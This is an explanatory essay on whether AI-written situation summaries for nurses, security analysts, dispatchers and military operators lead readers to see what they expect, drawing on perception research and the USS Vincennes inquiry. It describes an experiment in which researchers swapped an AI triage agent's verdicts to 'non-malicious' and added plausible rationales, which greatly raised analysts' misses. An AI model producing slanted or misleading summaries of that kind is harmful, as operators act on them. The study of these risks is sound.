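# Can AI-written situation summaries lead human operators to see what they expect?

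## What is an AI-written situation summary, and how could it mislead without being false?

When a child leaves surgery at Children's Health, a hospital system in Dallas, the intensive care nurse who takes over reads a summary that an AI tool wrote from the surgeon's notes. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) describes how surgeons there introduced the tool in 2026 and how nurses then checked its output. The summary the nurse reads is a situation summary, a short account of what is happening that takes the place of longer or more numerous reports, logs or sensor readings. Its reader is an operator, someone who must watch a situation and act on it, such as a nurse, dispatcher, security analyst or naval watch officer.

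In an invented case, a nurse receives a thirteen-year-old after surgery and reads an AI-written summary: "Spinal fusion completed as planned. Blood loss within the expected range. Stable on transfer, drowsy after pain relief." Each statement is true. The surgeon also recorded two falls in blood pressure near the end of the operation, both corrected with fluids, but the summary omits them. An hour later the patient is hard to rouse and the pulse is climbing. Strong pain relief makes people drowsy, and pain can raise the pulse, but in a patient whose blood pressure has already fallen twice, the same signs could mean internal bleeding. By omitting the falls, the summary may affect which explanation the nurse thinks of first.

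### From many reports to one paragraph

Large language models write these summaries. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then train it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions such as "summarise these notes for the receiving nurse". To write a summary, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token therefore depends on the instruction, the reports and the summary so far. Once the summary contains the word "stable", a sentence that fits with "stable" becomes more likely to follow.

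Many systems run a search before the model writes its answer. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that works this way, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches patient data, hospital documents and medical literature for material relevant to the request, and the model writes its answer from the results. The answer can therefore omit a fact either because the search missed the record containing it or because the model had the record but left the fact out. The text reads equally smoothly in both cases, and nothing on the screen marks the gap unless the designers have added a way to show it.

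### Where operators read AI summaries

The European hospital first piloted the assistant with 28 physicians for one month. Summarising, looking things up and drafting notes made up more than 70% of the use. The hospital then opened the assistant to all staff, and by December 2025 Yuksel reported 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations over five months. Users sent less feedback than during the pilot, which Yuksel takes as a sign that people stop reporting on a tool once it becomes routine. If so, a hospital receives the fewest reports of a summariser's mistakes when most of its staff depend on it. Suppliers are also building summaries into record systems. Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*, covers one that Oracle Health launched for American hospital nurses in September 2026.

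In security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions, the text is often shorter. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product on the company's behalf before its general release. The product sorts the suspicious emails that employees report and shows the analyst a verdict on each one, malicious or not, with a brief rationale. This is a very short situation summary, and like longer ones, it tells the analyst what the evidence amounts to before the analyst has opened it.

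The most recent figures for emergency dispatch come from December 2026. *Survey: 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI* (Carey, 2026) reports the answers of 740 emergency communications professionals in the United States. *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026), published a day later, apparently covers the same survey, which it credits to the professional association APCO International and to RapidSOS, a company that sells AI software to such centres. The two figures probably differ because only the higher one counts centres that are merely exploring AI. Respondents most wanted AI for transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating, so neither figure measures how many dispatchers read summaries. RapidSOS does sell software that merges voice, text, video and sensor data into a single picture of an emergency.

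Military use is larger and harder to observe from outside. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, US Central Command was using Anthropic's Claude in March 2026 inside the Maven Smart System, which generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage after a strike. Claude served as an interface that connected the system's other modules and simplified the operator's work, but it did not recommend targets directly. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports traffic on the Pentagon's generative AI platform in September 2026, though the count does not show how many users were reading summaries. Many Pentagon staff officers spend their days on papers and briefings for their seniors, and *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), an essay by a former staff officer, argues that agencies can hand much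 of this work to AI.

### Why operators want them

Security analysts receive more alerts than they can read. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports tens of thousands a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, a Russian trade-press article on AI investigators in monitoring centres, cites a survey of 1,450 practitioners that found a lower figure of nearly 3,000 alerts a day for the average organisation, with 63% never dealt with. Antipov notes that these figures are self-reported rather than taken from system logs, and that Vectra AI, the company behind the survey, sells threat detection. Even at the lower figure, most alerts go unread, and an imperfect summary of an alert that no one would otherwise open is a gain. As an example of what can happen without one, *CORTEX* (2025)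 cites the break-in at the American retailer Target, where security products raised alerts but the warnings were lost among the noise.

People who read the raw material miss things too. In Bono's trial, analysts who worked without AI caught 79% of the malicious emails, and fewer than half of the emails they called malicious were malicious. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced analysts typically detect 85 to 90% of attacks under time pressure, compared with 97.1% for the AI agent it evaluates. The comparison is loose because the human range comes from general operational data and the analysts did not take the same test, but it would be hard to argue from either source that reading without AI is a safe default.

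Commanders want speed above all. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University attributes their interest to the amount of information they must integrate quickly before life-and-death decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command has said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. In emergency dispatch, *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), a review by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, attributes the pressure to rising call volumes and too few staff.

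The Dallas nurses evaluated 117 summaries on nine attributes and rated the AI versions above the surgeons' own on seven. The AI text spelled out abbreviations and was easier to follow, though it took longer to read. It was also "not always accurate or up-to-date", and Lindsey Patto, one of the nurse leaders who presented the work, said that some passages made a nurse stop and wonder whether the surgeon had meant that. The ratings measure the quality of the text, not what happened to the patients. But text that is clear, well organised and occasionally wrong or out of date can easily give readers a firm expectation on a weak basis.

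The surgeon's own note is also a summary that leaves things out and puts something first. A fair test of an AI summary compares it with whatever the operator would otherwise have had, which may be a colleague's summary, some of the raw reports, or nothing.

### Four links from source to action

For a summary to lead an operator into seeing what they expect, and for that to matter, four things have to happen in turn:

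1. The source material becomes a summary, which keeps some facts, drops others and settles on one wording.
2. The summary creates an expectation in the operator.
3. The expectation changes what the operator notices in later evidence.
4. The changed perception alters an action.

In the invented case, the summary leaves out the two falls in blood pressure, so the nurse expects a routine recovery with some drowsiness. When the child is hard to wake, the nurse attributes it to sedation and gives the rising pulse little thought. The nurse then calls the surgeon forty minutes late or not at all.

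The chain can break at any link. A better summary would have kept the blood pressure. A nurse who skims or distrusts the summary may form no expectation from it. Nurses will notice a loud enough alarm even if they don't expect it, and a ward rule requiring a blood test for any patient with a rising pulse triggers the right action whatever the nurse believes. If each of the four links held half the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would be completed once in sixteen cases. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why we can conclude little about the whole chain from evidence about one link. The Dallas ratings, for example, are evidence of how good the summaries are, but not of what nurses noticed at the bedside afterwards.

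Some writers treat the whole chain as established. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American military AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm, picks one, and asks for strike options. A person authorises every step, but the system has already set which targets are on the list and in what order. The mechanism is plausible, but the memo argues for it from known ways that people and AI systems fail. It does not measure how often an analyst given the same intelligence in another form would have chosen differently.

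### False, selective and slanted summaries

The usual worry about AI summaries is that they will contain false statements. A summary that described the patient's blood pressure as steady throughout the operation would be false, and anyone could catch the error by checking the notes. CSET warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and make up justifications for it. A statement can also become false after it is written. "Stable" may have been right at two o'clock but wrong by four, when the nurse reads it as current.

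A selective account is true in every sentence but leaves out something that would have changed the reader's mind. The nurse's three sentences are an example. Checking each one against the notes would turn up no error, because the problem is an omission. To find it, someone has to start from the notes and look for what the sentences leave out. Antipov describes a similar case in security work, in which an AI investigator concludes that there are no signs of an attack although it never received the network log. That conclusion may accurately describe the records the system had, but an analyst shouldn't take it to mean that the network is safe, because the missing log could have shown an attack.

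A summary can also include every fact and still favour one reading through its wording or order. Suppose the summary had begun, "Blood pressure fell twice near the end of the operation and recovered with fluids", and gone on to say that the patient was drowsy after pain relief, stable on transfer, with blood loss in the expected range and the fusion completed as planned. If the same facts were reversed, with the successful fusion first and the blood pressure last, the summary would still be true and complete, but it would prepare the nurse for a quiet shift rather than for trouble. The phrase "drowsy after pain relief" also suggests that the medicine caused the drowsiness, without stating that it did. There is no neutral version to compare these with, because every summary has to put something first, so slant, unlike falsehood, is a matter of degree.

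The two headlines about emergency centres may be an everyday example. If they describe the same survey, both can be accurate, yet a reader who saw only "two-thirds" would get a different impression from one who saw only "42%".

### Expectancy bias and its neighbours

Psychologists have separate names for the ways a reader's judgement can go wrong here. *Expectancy bias* is the tendency to perceive or interpret evidence as what one already expects. *Scenario fulfilment* is when an operator unconsciously distorts incoming data to fit a whole story already in mind. The term is familiar from the inquiry into the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Confirmation bias* is broader and covers seeking, weighing or recalling evidence in favour of a view one already holds. A nurse with confirmation bias might check the drug chart, which would explain the drowsiness,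 and never check the wound drain, while a nurse with expectancy bias might look straight at the drain and misjudge the amount of blood as normal.

Two more of these biases concern how the summary creates the expectation. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by how the same facts are worded, such as "blood pressure recovered twice" instead of "blood pressure fell twice". *Anchoring* means adjusting too little from the first figure or description one sees. A nurse who has read that the patient is stable may shift only to "slightly less stable" on evidence that would have alarmed a colleague who had not read the summary.

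The last two terms concern how much weight people give a machine's output. *Automation bias* is giving it too much, either by following it when it is wrong or by missing what the machine did not flag. *Algorithm aversion* is giving it too little. Both can occur in one organisation, and Canter's list of the risks of automating staff work includes distrusting valid machine output and giving in to automation bias under stress.

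Expectancy bias and automation bias are easy to confuse because they can produce the same mistake. Automation bias depends on who or what the operator thinks a message comes from, while expectancy bias depends on what the message says. An operator who accepts a verdict because the system is usually right may never look at the evidence, so their perception of it may not be distorted at all. Expectancy bias could occur even if the same summary came from a trusted colleague. It could also affect an operator who thinks poorly of AI and opens the full record to check, but then reads it with the summary in mind. The two biases therefore call for different remedies, since a warning that the tool makes mistakes may make operators defer to it less without changing what they expect to see.

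Bono's trial shows how hard it can be to tell whether analysts deferred to the AI's verdict or examined the email and saw the harmless message they had been led to expect. Bono took malicious emails, switched the agent's verdict to "non-malicious", and attached a harmless-sounding rationale to suit each email. Analysts who saw the verdict and could open the rationale missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working without AI missed 17%. Both deference and expectation may have contributed to the extra misses. The emails also sat in a part of the queue where nearly everything else was harmless. Bono recorded what analysts decided and how long they took, but these data cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by showing some analysts the same verdict and rationale under a colleague's name, and asking all analysts afterwards what they had noticed in the email.

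## How does an expectation change what a person notices?

Psychologists can use playing cards to study expectation without the deference that complicates Bono's trial. Card players know that spades are black, so someone who looks at a red spade and reports a black one is not deferring to anybody. Psychologists have studied expectation with cards, blurred pictures, lung scans and short written problems, and few of these experiments involve advice from a machine.

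An expectation can affect attention (which things in view a person takes in), search (where they look and when they stop), interpretation (what they take a thing to be) or memory (what they retain, and what later feels familiar). The distinction matters in practice because moving a fact to the top of the screen may help a nurse whose attention was elsewhere, but it won't help one who has read it and explained it away.

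### Cards in the wrong colours

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each. Between one and four of the five were trick cards with the colour reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black three of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row. After every exposure, the students reported everything they saw or thought they saw.

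Participants needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but at one second they had still not recognised about one in ten trick cards.

We learn more from their wrong answers than from the delay. At some point, 27 of the 28 students reported a trick card as an ordinary one, for example by calling the red six of spades an ordinary six of spades or a six of hearts. Half of them described the red trick cards as an in-between colour, such as purple, or black in red light. Sixteen became confused, including one who was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Six remarked that the symbols were the wrong way up but still named the wrong suit. They were right about the symbols, since spades and hearts point in opposite directions, but two of the six never worked out what this meant. A person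 can therefore notice that something is wrong and still keep the explanation it contradicts.

The students were looking straight at a single card and had nothing else to do, so the expectation must have acted mainly on interpretation. It is harder to say whether it changed what they saw or only what they guessed after a glimpse, but the purple spades suggest it changed what they saw. Colours look unstable when shown so briefly, and the experimenters' red paint was a little muddy. But the normal red cards had the same paint, and only 15% of students gave those an in-between colour.

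Students also learned to expect trick cards. Those who saw one before any other card needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it. The time fell to 230 milliseconds after one earlier trick card, and to 84 after two or three. Earlier practice with normal cards did not help, so familiarity with the device can't explain most of the improvement, although Bruner and Postman could not completely separate its effect from that of learning to expect trick cards.

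This experiment is small and old. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only one re-examination, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung dispute Bruner and Postman's explanation that people resist seeing what does not fit. The fourfold delay comes from one group of students, so it can't be assumed to apply to a hospital ward.

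Bruner returned to the subject with Mary Potter in 1964, in an experiment that *Object Recognition’s Garden Path* describes as widely cited. Viewers watched a blurred picture gradually come into focus. Those who started with a very blurred version recognised the picture later than those who started with a clearer one, even though they had been looking for longer. Bruner and Potter attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of giving up wrong guesses. Wyatt and Campbell, at another laboratory, had reported similar interference in 1951. Here too the effect is on how people interpret what they see, and they carry the early guess forward in memory. The nearest equivalent in an operator's work is a summary written from the first fragmentary reports of an incident, although Bruner and Potter's viewers made their own guesses rather than being given one.

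### Looking without noticing

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search a series of scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not see it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else.

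A gorilla has no clinical importance, so a better test uses something that matters to the patient. Williams and colleagues, whose work Hults and colleagues also review, gave 50 radiologists a similar nodule task in which the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall and the radiologists were searching inside it, so where they looked probably also contributed to the misses.

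The right expectation can also help a person notice more. In a study of 60 patients with known lesions, radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. The researchers told two radiologists to look for that type of lesion, and these two found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

An expectation can also change how people search without changing what they find. In another experiment in the review, radiologists learned whether a patient was a liver or kidney donor before examining the abdominal scan. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but detected no more abnormalities in it than in the other organ.

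The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people notice unexpected objects. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But when de Cassai and colleagues hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray and sent it to 699 anaesthetists and trainees, only 34 reported it, and years of experience made little difference. Hults and colleagues add that tests of memory and attention barely predict who will notice an unexpected object, so a control room can't solve the problem by hiring people who score well on them. They also warn that most of the medical experiments are not strict tests. Some used several odd objects, for instance, and a person who spots one may start looking for others.

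Operators mostly read text, and one experiment tested readers. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don’t blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. The researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence among those about the patient's bones in one report. For some physicians it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 of 44 noticed it. For the others it was a normal finding about the pupils reacting to light, which no scan can show, and only 10 of 46 noticed it. The real numbers may be higher, because the researchers counted only physicians who marked or mentioned the sentence, and a busy doctor has little reason to comment on a normal result. Still, far more readers missed the sentence that sounded medical than the absurd one, and the facts that an operator needs to catch, such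 as two brief falls in blood pressure, also sound ordinary.

### The same facts in other words

Wording can change a decision even when the reader has taken in every fact. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain programme.

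The wording changed how the students interpreted the outcomes, specifically how they valued them. The students did not overlook anything. Tversky and Kahneman compare a frame to the viewpoint from which someone sees two mountains, but this is an analogy, and the experiment does not show that wording changes perception. A sceptic could add that "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200", in which case the two versions differ slightly in meaning.

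How a text groups its facts can matter as much as its wording. Tversky and Kahneman also gave 150 people two gambling decisions at once, and only 3% picked a pair of options that was plainly better than the most popular pair. When another 86 people were shown the combined gains and losses of each pair, all of them chose the better one. A summary that lists two alerts separately could hide what they mean together, even if it reports both correctly.

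Framing has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. They measured each effect with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The disease problem produced a d of 0.60, about half of the original 1.13. That is roughly a gap of just under 30 percentage points instead of 50, which is still large. Anchoring was stronger than in the original work, with d values between 1.17 and 2.42. For example, participants who first saw a figure far too high or too low for the height of Mount Everest gave estimates closer to that figure.

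The same project found that people agreed more with a quotation when they believed George Washington had said it than when they believed Osama bin Laden had (d = 0.32). Source and wording can therefore have separate effects.

### Why a familiar sentence seems truer

Fluency is the ease with which a person takes something in. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a printed statement true when its colour contrast made it easy to read. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. People rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues estimated that exact repetition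 raises truth ratings by about half a standard deviation.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses a diffusion model to examine how repetition makes a claim seem truer. The model treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two answers, here "true" or "false". Repetition could make evidence for "true" build up faster, or it could make the person start closer to "true". In one experiment, 81 people judged whether one-word answers to questions were true, having seen some of the questions before. They read the repeated questions faster and started closer to "true" on them. Evidence for "true" also built up faster for repeated questions than for new ones when the researchers included reading time in the model, but not when they modelled only the time spent on the answer.

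Fluency acts through memory to influence whether people judge something to be true, but these experiments do not show that it changes what they notice. The Dallas nurses found the AI text easier to follow than the surgeons' notes, so its statements may also have seemed more credible, but nobody measured that. The effect of fluency on judgements of truth shrinks over time, and Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues report in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that it is absent when people process the statements with accuracy in mind. An operator who reads a summary to check it may therefore be less susceptible to this effect than one who reads it only to catch up.

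### What "priming" does and does not mean

People often say that a summary "primes" its reader. Psychologists use the word for two kinds of effect, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. In semantic priming, a word makes related words easier to recognise, so people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat". *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) found this effect in data from 25,163 people across 19 languages. The effect is robust but modest, since recognising a related word sooner is very different from misreading a patient's pulse.

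Social priming is the much bolder claim that incidental cues change people's attitudes and behaviour without their realising it. In the best-known experiment, published by Bargh, Chen and Burrows in 1996, people who had worked with words associated with old age walked more slowly when they left the laboratory. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and automatic timing and found no effect. When they then manipulated what the experimenters believed in a second experiment, participants slowed down only if the experimenters expected them to. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior* lists two replications of the walking study, both failures. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critic's review, calculates that the studies published by 2012 were already compatible with anything from a slightly reversed effect to a very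 large one. When results did not match Bargh's, researchers had presented them as discoveries about when the effect occurs, so few readers recognised them as failed replications.

Other social priming results have also replicated poorly. Klein and colleagues tested whether seeing an American flag makes people more conservative and whether seeing money makes them more supportive of the existing social system, and found effects close to zero for both. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments as exactly as possible. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams found a significant effect in the original direction, and their average effect size was d = 0.002. Of the 18 attempts that included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded.

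Priming research still has defenders. Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled the wider literature and concluded that the effect is real and survives statistical corrections for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction can fully remove the bias in a literature where journals favoured positive results. Other defenders argue that priming depends on delicate conditions that outsiders fail to recreate. The independent replications seem the better guide, and an effect that appears only when its discoverers run the study would hardly matter in a control room.

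None of this refutes the idea that summaries create expectations. An operator reads a summary deliberately and has good reason to think it describes the situation, whereas social priming relies on cues unrelated to the task. For the same reason, social priming experiments are not evidence that summaries mislead.

### When an expectation is rational

Expectations usually help. Without them the students could not have recognised a normal card in 28 milliseconds, and radiologists found more lesions when they knew what to look for. Even a student who glimpsed a reddish spade and said "heart" was making a sensible guess, because spades are almost always black. Whether it is rational to rely on an expectation depends on where it came from and how far the person revises it in response to new evidence.

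Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives how much an expectation should change in response to new evidence. In its simplest form, which uses odds, a person multiplies the prior odds (the odds before the new evidence) by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true than if it were false.

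In a hypothetical case, an operator sees an unidentified aircraft on radar. On this route, one such aircraft in five has turned out to be hostile and the rest civilian, so the prior odds that it is hostile are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A sensor then reports a signal that a hostile aircraft is three times as likely to produce as a civilian one. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or 3 chances in 7 (about 43%), so the aircraft is still more likely to be civilian.

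Next an AI-written summary appears: "Sensor data suggest a hostile aircraft." The model wrote it from the same sensor report, but the operator treats it as a second piece of evidence and multiplies the odds by three again. The odds are now 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, and "hostile" has become the leading explanation even though the operator has received no new evidence.

Then the aircraft climbs, which is five times as likely if it is civilian. An operator who counted the sensor report once should divide the odds by five, from 3 to 4 down to 3 to 20, or 13%. The operator who counted it twice decides that the climb is a radar fault and stays at 69%.

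That operator has made two separate errors, and either could occur without the other:

| Probability that the aircraft is hostile | Gives the climb its proper weight | Explains the climb away |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the sensor report once | 13% | 43% |
| Counts the sensor report twice | 31% | 69% |

The prior of 1 to 4 is a reasonable expectation because it comes from what happened with earlier aircraft, and ignoring it would be a mistake. It would become unsound if the operator applied it to a different route. It would also be unsound if it came from an earlier summary that already reflected the sensor report, because the operator would then count that report twice.

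Double counting means treating evidence from one source as if it came from two. If the summary had drawn on a second, independent sensor of the same strength, 9 to 4 would have been correct. An operator who read only the summary would have been right to multiply by three once. When a summary does not name its sources, the reader cannot tell which case applies. The illusory truth effect may make this worse, because a repeated statement can seem truer even to a reader who knows that the repetition adds no evidence.

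Discounting is harder to judge from outside because doubting a reading is sometimes reasonable. If the radar had been showing false climbs all day, a climb on the screen might be only twice as likely from a civilian aircraft as from a hostile one, and the correct odds of "hostile" would be 3 to 8, or 27%. But as long as the reading is at all more likely from a civilian aircraft, the probability of "hostile" has to fall. Staying at 69% makes sense only if the reading carries no information, and the operator needs a reason to believe that, such as a fault log. Believing that the aircraft is hostile is not enough, because the climb is evidence against that belief.

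An operator who never noticed the climb would also stay at 69%, but because of a failure of attention or search. Teaching operators to weigh evidence would not help prevent that failure.

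## What have investigations found when operators saw what they expected?

After some accidents, investigators can compare what operators believed with what their instruments recorded. One of the fullest comparisons concerns the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the Airbus, on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

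Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with comments by General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second where the radar placed the aircraft, what its transponder sent and which buttons many of the operators pressed.

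### What the crew expected that morning

The Vincennes had been in the Gulf for about six weeks. In late June, headquarters told the crew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, which military and civilian aircraft shared. Intelligence reports also predicted an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield while American ships fought Iranian vessels. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors, and commanders had since received rules stressing that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first.

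Standing orders added to these expectations. Crews had to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they learned otherwise. Written guidance also warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that would seem to behave normally until the last moment. For a crew that takes this guidance literally, normal flying is little evidence either way under Bayes' rule, because an attacker and an airliner are about equally likely to fly normally.

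The aircraft's radio silence was also weaker evidence of hostility than it seemed. The briefing for newly arrived ships noted that neither Iranian military aircraft nor commercial ones would answer on the military distress frequency. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, still counted the aircraft's failure to answer on the military and civilian frequencies among his reasons for thinking it was hostile.

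Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, whereas F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. On an ordinary morning, an unidentified departure was therefore more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. But the Vincennes began firing on Iranian gunboats at 06:43 GMT, and four minutes later an aircraft took off and headed towards the ship. Crowe thought it prudent to assume that the two events were connected. It was reasonable for the crew to expect a hostile aircraft at first, but how they handled the evidence that followed is harder to judge.

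### How "possible F-14" became "F-14"

Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. A sailor checked the airline timetable and did not find a match. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) attributes this partly to the delay, a time-zone difference and the darkness of the ship's combat information centre.

At about 06:50 the identification supervisor, who monitored transponder signals, reported a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The signal may well have been real, but it did not come from the Airbus. The supervisor had selected the Airbus as it left the runway, but the window in which the equipment picked up replies did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds the window stayed near the airfield while the Airbus flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

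According to Fogarty's timeline, the supervisor announced a "possible F-14". Another operator then tagged the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screen, and Rogers's main air defence adviser told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was inbound. If the timeline is right, the word "possible" disappeared within about a minute. Crist quotes the supervisor's announcement differently, as "breaks as F-14", which would mean the supervisor expressed little doubt from the start.

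Several people in the room also believed the ship's signals intelligence section had reported an F-14. Fogarty thought it probably had, but the section denied it. If the denial was true, the crew were counting a single source twice.

The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had no working data link and could not check the identification. He agreed that the Vincennes could fire, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His agreement gave Rogers no new evidence about what the aircraft was. The ship then broadcast warnings to an "Iranian F-14" on the military frequency and to an "unknown aircraft" on the civilian one. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

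Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar or other emissions typical of a fighter. He was therefore not simply ignoring contrary evidence. He then heard reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat.

### What the tapes showed

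| | What crew members reported or remembered | What the ship recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code, 1100, and a general code, 6675 | Only a general code, 6760 |
| Altitude at about 15 miles | 7,700 feet (an air controller) | 11,000 feet |
| Altitude shortly before launch | 7,800 feet and descending (the identification supervisor) | About 12,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed shortly before launch | 445 knots (the identification supervisor) | About 380 knots |

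The aircraft climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its air corridor, though more than three miles from the centre line.

Some entries in the middle column may not describe what people saw before the missiles were launched. Another controller remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, but had attached a real altitude to the wrong moment. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it was falling into the sea. Fogarty also attributed the wrong transponder codes to imperfect recall, so much of the disagreement with the tapes may come from errors people made when remembering the event later.

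That can't explain everything, because Rogers and his air-defence adviser testified that they heard reports of a descent before the firing order. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 06:53:45. That leaves roughly 20 seconds in which the false reports could have affected his decision. The inquiry's list of circuits that the ship recorded doesn't include the internal voice circuit used for these reports, so the exact words apparently survive only in testimony.

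### Who spoke of "scenario fulfilment"

The gap between the tapes and the testimony puzzled Fogarty, so he asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps. They arrived after the hearings had closed. Relying heavily on their conclusions, he wrote that the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer reporting the aircraft's movements, appeared to have distorted data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". He called this "scenario fulfillment". The passage is the twelfth general opinion in the U.S. Department of Defense report, not a finding of fact.

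Crist also used the term, quoting an expert's view that the concept "could be seen as applying in this case". Crist argued that the coordinator could not have been reading from the console, which would have shown a steady climb. The expert explained that someone who is certain that an F-14 is attacking may reject information that doesn't fit. The term therefore seems to have entered the inquiry through the medical advisers, and both Fogarty and Crist used it cautiously. Crowe did not use it in his endorsement, and he called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake.

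Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which really was falling, and listeners may have taken the numbers for altitude. If they heard "twelve" and then "eleven" as thousands of feet, expectation may have shaped how they interpreted the words, but the coordinator would have read the display correctly. Or the coordinator may have misread the display and swapped range and altitude.

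Cox gives another explanation. The Vincennes had tracked Flight 655 as number 4474 for about a minute before switching to 4131, the number another ship had given it. In this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and received an accurate answer about a different aircraft, an American jet descending towards its carrier more than 100 miles away. Fogarty wrote that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out Rogers having asked about 4474.

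His timeline supports part of Cox's account. It shows that another ship reported a friendly aircraft as track 4474, and that a Vincennes operator briefly selected this track. It was moving at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the identification supervisor remembered for the Airbus. But the system dropped the track 40 seconds later, so it may have been gone before the last reports of a descent. The mix-up could explain some of the false numbers, but perhaps not all of them.

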